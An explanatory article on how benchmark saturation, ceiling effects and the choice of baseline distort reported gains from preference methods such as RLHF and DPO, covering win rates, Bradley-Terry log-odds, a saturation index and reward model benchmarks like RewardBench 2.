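# How benchmark saturation and lopsided baselines distort measured gains from preference methods

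## What a reported gain from a preference method measures

Preference methods train or steer a language model with judgments of which of two or more answers to a prompt is better. Developers apply them after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. For most requests, such as those for an explanation, a letter or advice, nobody can write a rule that identifies a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), and researchers keep publishing variants of both.

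A paper that proposes a variant usually supports it with either reward model accuracy or a win rate. Reward model accuracy is the share of test items on which a scoring model ranks the better answer first. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats a fixed opponent's. The reported gain is the increase in one of these numbers over an older method.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

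Preference methods learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters blue light more than longer wavelengths. The other mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator chooses the first. Annotators can be people or language models. One collection that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used to train reward models in *RewardBench 2* has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

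A reward model learns from such pairs. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, researchers borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. Each contestant has a strength s, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

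P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference in strength of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change these probabilities, so a single strength score means little on its own.

In a reward model, the contestants are answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the model so that the formula gives high probability to the annotators' choices. The penalty for one pair is −ln σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), which is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

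The same formula ranks chatbots, with each chatbot as a contestant. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous chatbots answer, and the visitor votes before the site reveals the chatbots' names. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. Chiang and colleagues estimate one strength for each chatbot from the votes. They had earlier used chess-style Elo ratings, but switched because the Bradley-Terry estimates have better statistical properties.

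The formula is an approximation. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that it assumes transitive preferences, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should tend to beat C. But people sometimes prefer C to A, for example when they judge each pair on a different quality.

### How the judgments reach the model

RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then train a reward model on preference pairs. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because otherwise the language model would end up giving only the single answer the reward model scores highest.

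DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi derive step by step that the best possible solution to the RLHF problem already contains the reward, so an answer's score can be calculated from how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was. DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the pairs, which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. SimPO, a popular variant, also drops the starting model from the calculation and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word).

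Best-of-N sampling steers a language model's output without training the model. The model generates N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This requires generating N times as much text per prompt. It is also a convenient way to test reward models. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt, then checked how good the chosen answers were.

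### Reward model accuracy

An accuracy benchmark for reward models consists of prompts whose better answer is already known. In RewardBench, the first widely used one, each prompt is paired with a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, whether by 0.01 or by 10, so guessing yields 50%.

In its successor, Malik and colleagues placed one correct answer among three wrong ones, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 25%. One item is a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is that it is acute and scalene. The three wrong answers are all that it is obtuse, and two of them give as the reason that 80° is greater than 90°. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the headline score is the plain average of the six domain scores. A prompt in the precise-instructions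 domain (160 prompts) therefore counts about three times as much as one in the staying-on-topic domain (495 prompts). One small domain, for questions with several right answers, has its own scoring rule.

Accuracy at ordering pairs is not comparable with accuracy at picking the best of four answers. If its errors were independent, a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would find the one right answer among four only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. RewardBench 2 also uses harder material, but some of the drop probably comes from the change in format.

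### Win rate

Accuracy tests the reward model, while the win rate tests the language model that people would use. Measuring a win rate requires a list of prompts, an opponent whose answers are the same for every model tested, and a judge, now usually another language model, that decides which of two answers is better. Using one fixed opponent saves money because it requires fewer verdicts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) needed 173,250 verdicts to compare 22 models with each other on 750 prompts, but 16,500 to compare them with one opponent.

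With ties counted as half, the calculation is:

win rate = 100% × (wins + ½ × ties) / prompts

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports 770 wins, 1 tie and 34 losses on 805 prompts for a model trained with DPO. Counting the tie as half a win gives a win rate of 770.5 / 805, or 95.7%.

The 805 prompts come from AlpacaEval, one of the two benchmarks that papers on preference methods cite most. Its first version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline, and its second uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. The software shuffles the order of the two answers, because judges can favour an answer for its position, and gives each half a win if they are identical. In the second version the judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

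In Arena-Hard, the other common benchmark, the judge gives its verdict in words. Under a version of the instructions reproduced in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the judge considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, then picks one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side through a tie to "significantly better" for the other. To compute a win rate, Don-Yehiya and colleagues convert the five verdicts to 1, ½ or 0, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

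The zero point of a win rate is 50%, the opponent's score against itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that swapping the two sides turns a score of x into 100% − x. The opponent's 50% score makes it easy to spot in a results table. For example, in the Arena-Hard results in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini scores exactly 50.0 on the hard prompts, with a margin of error of zero.

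A win rate depends on the opponent as well as the model. One model in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) scores 94% on the first version of AlpacaEval and 18% on the second, which compares it with a stronger opponent.

The reported gain also depends on the judge. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. They therefore proposed a length-controlled win rate, which many papers now treat as the main result. They fit a logistic model to the judge's verdicts, much like Bradley-Terry but with added terms for the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. They then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. With this correction, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. Length is only one source of error. *How to Correctly Report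 LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with human votes on the same Chatbot Arena pairs and finds that the raw verdicts can rank models in the wrong order.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers use the word "baseline" for two things, and both affect a reported gain. Dubois and colleagues use it for GPT-4 Turbo, the opponent whose answers every tested model has to beat. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for SimPO and AlphaDPO, the competing methods that the new method is supposed to improve on. That paper reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates, so GPT-4 Turbo is also the opponent there.

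In a typical result, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that its new method, CPO, reaches a win rate of 25.15% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.60% for DPO. Both are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, so the gain of 0.55 points is the difference between two separate contests, and the judge never compares a CPO answer directly with a DPO answer. On 805 prompts, that gain corresponds to between four and five wins. The margin is larger on Arena-Hard, where CPO scores 32.6% and the runner-up, SimPO, scores 30.0%.

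Either baseline can distort the gain. An opponent that is far too weak or too strong hides differences between methods, while a badly trained competing method creates a difference that has little to do with the new idea. DPO is a training recipe rather than one particular model, so its results depend on how it is carried out. For DPO applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* gives an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 24.60%, while *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* gives 39.49%. The two papers used different versions of the training data, and other settings may have differed too. The gap of 14.89 points between the two DPO results is about 27 times the 0.55 points that CPO gained.

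"Baseline" has other meanings too. Malik and colleagues use "random baseline" for the score that guessing would produce. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), the "SFT baseline" is the model before any preference training, and how other models compare with it depends on the benchmark and judge. The paper uses Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, to retest models that the creators of SimPO had released. Every preference-trained model scores below the SFT baseline, in contrast to the same models' results on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, another benchmark with a language model as judge.

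### An example with 100 prompts

Suppose an old and a new version of a model each answer 100 prompts, and a judge compares each answer with a weak opponent's. On 80 of the prompts, the opponent's answer is so poor that both versions beat it, as almost any competent model would. On the other 20, which are harder to win, the old version wins 10 and the new version wins 16.

| | Old version | New version | Gain |
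|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on the 80 easy prompts | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Wins on the other 20 prompts | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Win rate on all 100 prompts | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| Win rate on the other 20 prompts | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

A paper would report a rise from 90% to 96%, but on the prompts that can separate the two versions, the rise is from 50% to 80%. The reported gain is the gain on those prompts multiplied by their share of the test (30 points × 20% = 6 points). If only 5 of the 100 prompts could separate the versions, the same 30-point gain on them would raise the overall score by 1.5 points. As models improve, fewer prompts can separate them, until the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers call this saturation.

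The 30-point figure rests on only 20 prompts, and even fewer may carry information about which version is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a prompt as informative for two models only if the models get different verdicts on it. If the new version wins all 10 prompts that the old version won, plus 6 more, only those 6 are informative, and all of them favour the new version. If their wins overlap as little as the totals allow, 14 prompts are informative, of which the new version wins 10 and the old version 4. The headline figures are 90% and 96% in both cases.

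## Converting accuracies and win rates to a scale without a ceiling

A model that already wins on 96% of prompts can gain at most 4 more points, however much better it becomes. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch near the maximum and stop reflecting improvements in quality. A floor effect is the same bunching near the minimum. Near either end of the scale, gaining one point takes more improvement than it does in the middle. The Bradley-Terry formula can correct for this by converting win rates to strengths that have no upper limit. The correction helps in comparing gains, but it has its own faults.

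### Ceilings in questionnaires and benchmarks

Health researchers check questionnaires for ceilings by counting the patients with the top score. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* defines a ceiling effect as more than 15% of patients reporting the highest possible score. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these patients or measure any further recovery.

We can count benchmark items in a similar way. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested three language models on 47 tasks in which an assistant has to plan around a user's preferences, such as a refusal to take late flights. A judge model scored how well each plan respected the preferences. Given the same description of the user, Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score on 2 tasks, GPT-4o on 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 35. Better plans could therefore raise Claude's score on only 12 of the 47 tasks.

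Scores can also bunch together without reaching the maximum. In *WordPolo* (2026), a word-guessing benchmark, GPT-4.1 scores 0.999 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.996 on a linear scale. These scores correspond to average best-guess ranks of about 47 and 163, where lower is better. A logarithmic scale separates the models clearly, at 0.697 and 0.598.

### From percentages to log-odds and Elo points

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference in strength into a win rate p. Solving it for the difference gives:

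s_A − s_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of winning. At a win rate of 90% the odds are 9, or nine wins for every loss. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and 3.48 at 97%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%.

To see how much a change in strength moves the win rate, write z for the difference in strength and differentiate p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)):

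dp/dz = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p)

A small change in strength therefore changes the win rate p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is largest at 50% and falls towards zero as the win rate nears 0% or 100%. The rule is less accurate for larger changes because the factor itself changes with p. The table gives exact results for a shift of 0.5 log-odds.

| Starting win rate | p(1 − p) | Win rate after the shift | Gain in points | Reduction in losses |
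|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 62.2% | 12.2 | 24% |
| 75% | 0.188 | 83.2% | 8.2 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 93.7% | 3.7 | 37% |
| 97% | 0.029 | 98.2% | 1.2 | 39% |

Elo points, familiar from chess, measure the same thing in different units. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks models by having the things they build compete, multiplies Bradley-Terry strengths by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, so that a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. Going from 50% to 60% adds about 70 Elo points. Going from 90% to 95% adds about 130, nearly twice as many, even though the gain in percentage points is half as large.

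This matters for gains of the size that papers report. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected 53 published win-rate improvements, with a median of about 7 points. A 7-point gain converts to about 49 Elo points if it starts at 50%, and about 222 if it starts at 90%. But the ceiling doesn't explain every small gain. CPO beat DPO by 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2, starting from 24.60%, where the win-rate scale is still fairly responsive, and that gain converts to only about 5 Elo points.

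Converting win rates to log-odds changes the size of the gap between two models but never their order against the same opponent, because log-odds rise whenever the win rate does. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, proves that average win rates and Bradley-Terry strengths also rank models in the same order when every model meets every other on the same tasks.

Accuracy benchmarks need an adjustment at the lower end, because a reward model that guesses on RewardBench 2 scores 25% instead of 0%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a logistic curve that starts at the guessing score c:

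score = c + (1 − c) × σ(z)

The slope of this curve is (score − c)(1 − score) / (1 − c). With c at 25%, the slope is 0.087 at scores of both 35% and 90%, so a point is as hard to gain just above the guessing score as near the top. With plain log-odds, the slope at 35% is 0.23, which is far too high if the guessing model is right. At 90% it is 0.090, so the adjustment hardly matters there.

### Why a method can seem to help strong models less

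Suppose a training method raises every model's log-odds of success by 0.5. A weak model goes from 50% to 62.2%, and a strong one from 90% to 93.7%. The method helps both equally on the log-odds scale, but a results table would show gains of 12.2 and 3.7 points, which makes it look less helpful for strong models.

Statisticians call it an interaction when one factor's effect depends on another, here when a method's effect depends on the strength of the model. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why many interactions depend on the choice of scale. He imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall drops further in one condition, so people seem to forget faster there. But recall is only an indicator of what the experimenter wants to measure, the information in memory. Loftus used four possible curves to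 convert the same recall data to information in memory. Under two of them forgetting was still faster in that condition, under the third it was equally fast in both, and under the fourth it was slower.

Loftus argued that researchers who don't know the curve can safely interpret only crossover interactions. For example, if a method raises the weak model's win rate and lowers the strong model's, no rescaling that keeps scores in order can turn the fall into a rise. But if the method helps both models and helps the strong one less, rescaling could remove or reverse that difference.

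Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes are equal in speed but not in time. They also checked a year of articles in a journal on ageing and found 66 significant interactions, of which they classed only 4 as impossible to remove by rescaling. When they gave example results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, only 4 recognised the problem.

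Shah's results on the planning tasks show how much the choice of scale can matter. Shah reports gains in the mean score, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The log-odds in the table are calculated from the same mean scores.

| Change to the description of the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured profile instead of retrieved past decisions | 21.0 points; 0.90 log-odds | 20.5 points; 1.07 log-odds | 14.4 points; 1.58 log-odds |
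| Adding a rule for resolving conflicts | 20.9 points; 0.89 log-odds | 10.6 points; 0.62 log-odds | 6.7 points; 0.97 log-odds |
| Adding worked examples | 9.4 points; 0.52 log-odds | 2.8 points; 0.21 log-odds | 0.2 points; 0.05 log-odds |

In points, every change helps Llama, the weakest model, most. In log-odds, the structured profile helps Claude most, the conflict rule shows no steady trend, and only the worked examples still help weaker models more. The log-odds are rough because they are calculated from average partial scores on 47 tasks, and Claude's depend heavily on the few tasks it hadn't already solved. The log-odds are good enough to cast doubt on a trend in points, but not to establish the opposite trend.

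Shah attributes the result for the worked examples to a lack of room for improvement, and looked for the same pattern within each model. Tasks with more room, as estimated from other test conditions, gained 6.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the rest. This supports Shah's explanation, but a comparison in points can't distinguish it from an equal increase in strength on every task, which would also produce smaller gains on easier tasks.

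### Statistical tests near a ceiling

A significance test doesn't remove the distortion. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, simulated groups with a fixed true difference and moved them towards the end of the scale. With ratings on a short scale, the measured difference shrank to zero and its confidence interval narrowed. Tests that can provide evidence for "no difference" then wrongly favoured it.

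Intervals near a ceiling are narrow partly because the ceiling removes variation in the scores. When *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* capped simulated test scores at 33, the cap distorted the variance even more than the mean. In Shah's study, the smallest effect of worked examples that the test could reliably detect was 7.8 points for Llama but 1.7 for Claude. The test looks more sensitive for Claude only because most of Claude's scores were perfect with or without the examples.

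Log-odds helped in some of Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations. With continuous scores between 0 and 1, the estimated difference stayed close to the true one, and its interval widened near the floor, as it should where the data are less informative. The conversion failed with whole-number scores out of 7. The estimated difference still shrank towards zero, and a rank-based test detected a difference up to 25 percentage points more often. Fitting a model made for ratings worked better. When Šimkovic and Träuble fitted the same kind of model that had generated the data, it recovered the true difference, again with wider intervals near the ceiling.

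Benchmark verdicts are usually discrete, and a single win has infinite log-odds. It is therefore better to fit a logistic model to the individual verdicts than to convert scores to log-odds and then run a standard test.

A ceiling also doesn't explain every missing effect. Šimkovic and Träuble re-examined a psychology experiment whose original author had attributed a failed replication to a ceiling. In their models, an effect of the original size would very probably have remained detectable despite the ceiling.

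### Where log-odds go wrong

The p(1 − p) rule applies when prompts are equally difficult, but a benchmark averages over prompts of varying difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of winning on half the prompts and a 90% chance on the other half, for a win rate of 50%. If its log-odds improve by 0.5 on every prompt, these chances rise to 15.5% and 93.7%, and the win rate rises to 54.6%. The log-odds of the win rate rise by only 0.18, little more than a third of the increase on each prompt. If every prompt had started at 50%, the win rate would have reached 62.2% and its log-odds would have risen by the full 0.5.

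Medical statisticians call this non-collapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an example in which a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 at every value of a background variable, but by only about 1.6 after averaging over that variable. The discrepancy comes from the arithmetic of averaging, so more data wouldn't remove it. Two papers on preference methods can therefore report different log-odds gains for the same improvement just because one used a more varied set of prompts.

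A logistic model with a difficulty term for each prompt, like the one behind length-controlled AlpacaEval, can estimate the shift within prompts instead. When the judge returns a probability, another option is to convert each verdict to log-odds separately. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) does this to estimate the quality gap between two answers. However, a probability of 90% converts to 2.2 log-odds and one of 99.99% to 9.2, so a few very confident verdicts can dominate the average gap.

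A single strength also hides differences between types of prompt. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) points out that there may be no set of Bradley-Terry scores, one per model, that reproduces win rates averaged over categories. A strength measured against one opponent may not carry over to others either. In *CHSM8* (2026), a study of chess models, one model is rated 1890 from its games against the Stockfish engine, and a rival is rated 2001. The gap implies that the first model should score about 35% against the rival, but it scored 57.5%.

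Log-odds are also unstable near 100%. On 805 prompts, turning one loss into a win adds less than 1 Elo point at a win rate of 50%, but about 5 at 95.7%. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. *ProactBench* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to the counts of both successes and failures, which gives 5.3 for 100 wins out of 100. Adding 0.1 instead would give 6.9, so the reported strength of a perfect model depends mostly on an arbitrary constant. If label or judge errors put the real ceiling below 100%, even a flawless model has finite log-odds, and the scale still compresses gains near that ceiling.

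Rescaling adds no information. With n independent prompts of equal difficulty, the standard error of a win rate is √(p(1 − p) / n), and the standard error of its log-odds is 1 / √(n p(1 − p)). The conversion stretches a small gain and its error by the same factor. On 805 prompts, a shift of 0.1 log-odds is about 1.4 standard errors at a 50% win rate and 0.5 at 97%, on either scale. Measuring log-odds as precisely at 97% as at 50% would take almost nine times as many prompts. Shah recommends harder tasks instead of more tasks of the same kind.

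### Choosing between points, log-odds and error reduction

Percentage points suit questions about the benchmark itself, such as how many more prompts a new model wins. They average correctly over easy and hard prompts, and Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to comparing observed scores as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of underlying ability. It is therefore sound to conclude that a method added 12 points to a weak model and 4 to a strong one, but concluding that the method works less well on strong models requires more evidence.

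Log-odds or Elo points are better for comparing gains from different starting scores, as long as the models are tested against the same opponent on the same prompts and no score is close to 0% or 100%. But both scales assume the Bradley-Terry model, and Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that there is no special reason to treat a log-odds scale as the true one. They suggest checking whether a pattern holds on several plausible scales. A stronger check is to match the starting scores, for instance by giving the strong model harder prompts so that both models begin near 50%. Equal shifts in strength then produce similar gains in percentage points, if the two sets of prompts are equally varied.

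Error reduction is the share of failures that a new method removes, whether those are losses or mistakes. It is easiest to interpret near the ceiling, where going from 90% to 95% halves the failures. Like other ratios of probabilities, it also avoids the averaging problem. If a method removes a third of the failures on every kind of prompt, it removes a third of them overall. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) draws the same distinction between risk ratios, which avoid the problem, and odds ratios, which do not. But error reduction can make tiny changes look impressive. Going from two failures to one is a 50% reduction whether the benchmark has 100 prompts or 1,000, so a paper that reports error reduction should also give both scores and the number of prompts.

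## Testing whether a benchmark still separates the best models

Rescaling a score can't recover a difference that the benchmark no longer detects. If the five best reward models score within the margin of error of each other, a new model that scores among them could be better or worse than the rest. It makes sense to check whether the benchmark still separates the best models before interpreting a gain on it.

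Researchers have used the word "saturated" loosely, sometimes for benchmarks on which models match people and sometimes for those with scores close to 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Five models stuck at around 30% on a set of hard problems would be an example, because a new training technique might later put one of them far ahead. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, since models that have passed it can still differ clearly. Saturation can be a good sign if models have really mastered the task.

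### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the scores of the best and the fifth-best model, s₁ and s₅, as fractions between 0 and 1, and calculate the gap:

Δ = s₁ − s₅

Next they estimate how much each score would vary by chance with a different sample of items:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff), where n_eff = n^α

Here n is the number of items and α is a setting between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.5. With α at 1, this is the usual standard error of a percentage. A lower α makes the benchmark count as smaller than it is. The standard error of the gap combines those of the two scores, and R expresses the gap as a multiple of it:

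SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

R = Δ / SE_Δ

The index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything smaller very low. They count a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or above.

These labels don't match the results of a significance test. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for a significant difference, gives an index of 0.02, which counts as low. The index reaches 0.7 only when the gap is smaller than 0.6 standard errors. A benchmark with an index of 0.1 therefore counts as far from saturated, even though its first and fifth models are statistically indistinguishable.

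The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it measures stagnation but not whether the models are near a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as being at the ceiling. For the same gap in points, the index is higher in the middle of the scale than near the top, because standard errors are largest at 50%. On a benchmark with 1,000 items and α at 0.5, scores of 51% and 49% give an index of 0.98, while 97% and 95% give 0.85. The reader therefore has to look at the scores to decide whether the models are near a ceiling.

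### Applying the index to RewardBench 2

The five best models in the RewardBench 2 paper by Malik and colleagues score 84.1, 82.1, 80.5, 80.0 and 79.5 on 1,865 prompts, a gap of 4.6 points between first and fifth. The index for these scores depends almost entirely on α.

| α | Number of prompts assumed | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 54.5 points | 0.08 | 0.99 | Very high |
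| 0.5 | 43 | 8.3 points | 0.55 | 0.73 | High |
| 1 | 1,865 | 1.3 points | 3.65 | 0.000002 | Very low |

RewardBench 2 is saturated at the default setting of α = 0.5, but raising α to only 0.52 would lower its saturation level from high to moderate. The benchmark also separates the first model from the fifth easily when the usual standard error is used.

Akhtar and colleagues chose an α of 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With α at 1, the largest ones would get tiny standard errors and so look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. Some reduction also makes statistical sense, because similar items carry less information than the same number of independent ones. But an α of 0.5 treats 1,865 prompts as only 43 independent ones, and nothing suggests the reduction should be that large. It also means that halving the standard error takes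 16 times as many items instead of the usual four.

Their sensitivity test shows that the index is reasonable for ranking benchmarks, but a label such as "high" means little without the value of α. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking from most to least saturated stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% kept their label. They report that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label, but RewardBench 2 moved from high to very low, skipping two labels.

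Another problem with setting α to 1 is that a benchmark that couldn't separate the models would usually count as low on the index. The best and worst of five scores will differ somewhat even if the five models are equally good. If their errors were independent, the expected gap would be about 1.6 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of 0.07. This doesn't change the conclusion for RewardBench 2, where the observed gap is 3.65 standard errors, because five equally good models would produce a gap above 2.7 standard errors only about 5% of the time.

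There is one more complication. The standard error formula assumes that the published score is the share of all 1,865 prompts that a model gets right, but it is the plain average of six domain scores. Writing p_d for the score in a domain and n_d for its number of prompts, the standard error of the average is:

SE(average) = (1/6) × √(sum over domains of p_d(1 − p_d) / n_d)

With the published domain scores, the standard error of the gap rises from 1.3 to 1.5 points and R falls from 3.65 to 2.97. This calculation is approximate because one domain has its own scoring rule. The first and fifth models are still clearly different, but the three smallest domains, which contain 24% of the prompts, now account for about 90% of the variance in the leader's score.

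The average also hides how much the domains differ. Malik and colleagues list domain scores for their 21 best models. For staying on topic, the five best score between 96.6 and 98.4, which leaves little room for improvement. For following precise instructions, the five best score between 54.4 and 66.3. This range is more than six times as wide, but because the domain has only 160 prompts, it amounts to 2.2 standard errors, compared with 1.8 for staying on topic. To separate the best models, the benchmark needs harder prompts for staying on topic and mainly more prompts for following precise instructions.

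### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text benchmarks for language models. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties. With α at 0.5, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

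Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but the trend in the saturation index with age was not statistically significant. In a single statistical model that included all the benchmark properties, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Citation counts added little once age was included. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for any fixed test, though a comparison of existing benchmarks can't establish the cause.

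Benchmarks with more items had lower saturation, but this result needs more caution because the number of items is part of the index. If a benchmark doubles in size and every score stays the same, the standard errors shrink and the index falls. Some of the association therefore comes from how the index is calculated. A larger test can still detect smaller differences.

Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, have stayed unsaturated through years of use. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. Multilingual benchmarks also looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger. There was no clear difference in saturation between the 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with open-ended answers.

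Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test data private does not prevent saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Keeping test data private is also meant to stop models from memorising the answers.

The method applies directly to reward model accuracy, which is an average over a fixed set of items. Akhtar and colleagues note that Elo ratings and judge scores need their own error estimates, so the formula shouldn't be applied unchanged to an AlpacaEval win rate.

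### How reward model benchmarks have aged

RewardBench, released in 2024, has about 3,000 pairs of answers in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. It soon became the standard test for reward models, and scores rose quickly. One reason may be how people built such benchmarks. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, point out that the better answer in a pair often came from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model, which is an easy way to get labels. A reward model can then score well by recognising the stronger model's style.

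Liu, Yao and colleagues built RM-Bench to try to fix this. GPT-4o wrote most of both the good and the bad answers, and the bad ones contain subtle errors. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer only replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model they tested gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. For maths and code, they had GPT-4o answer each problem several times, then used known solutions and software tests to pick one correct and one incorrect answer. The best of nearly 40 reward models averaged 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

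Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from real, previously unreleased conversations with chatbots, and checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. They verified answers differently in each domain. For factual questions, two language models judged each answer independently and had to agree on whether it was accurate. For precise instructions, such as to answer without using the letter u, software checked whether the answer complied. One domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores.

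In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested many reward models on all three benchmarks, and the table shows some of their results. The last two rows are models their company, Skywork, trained on a new collection of preference pairs. The final row is an experimental version that used more of the collection.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
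| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2 | 72.1 | 56.3 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 69.2 | 66.5 |
| LDL-Reward, 27B | 95.0 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 96.4 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
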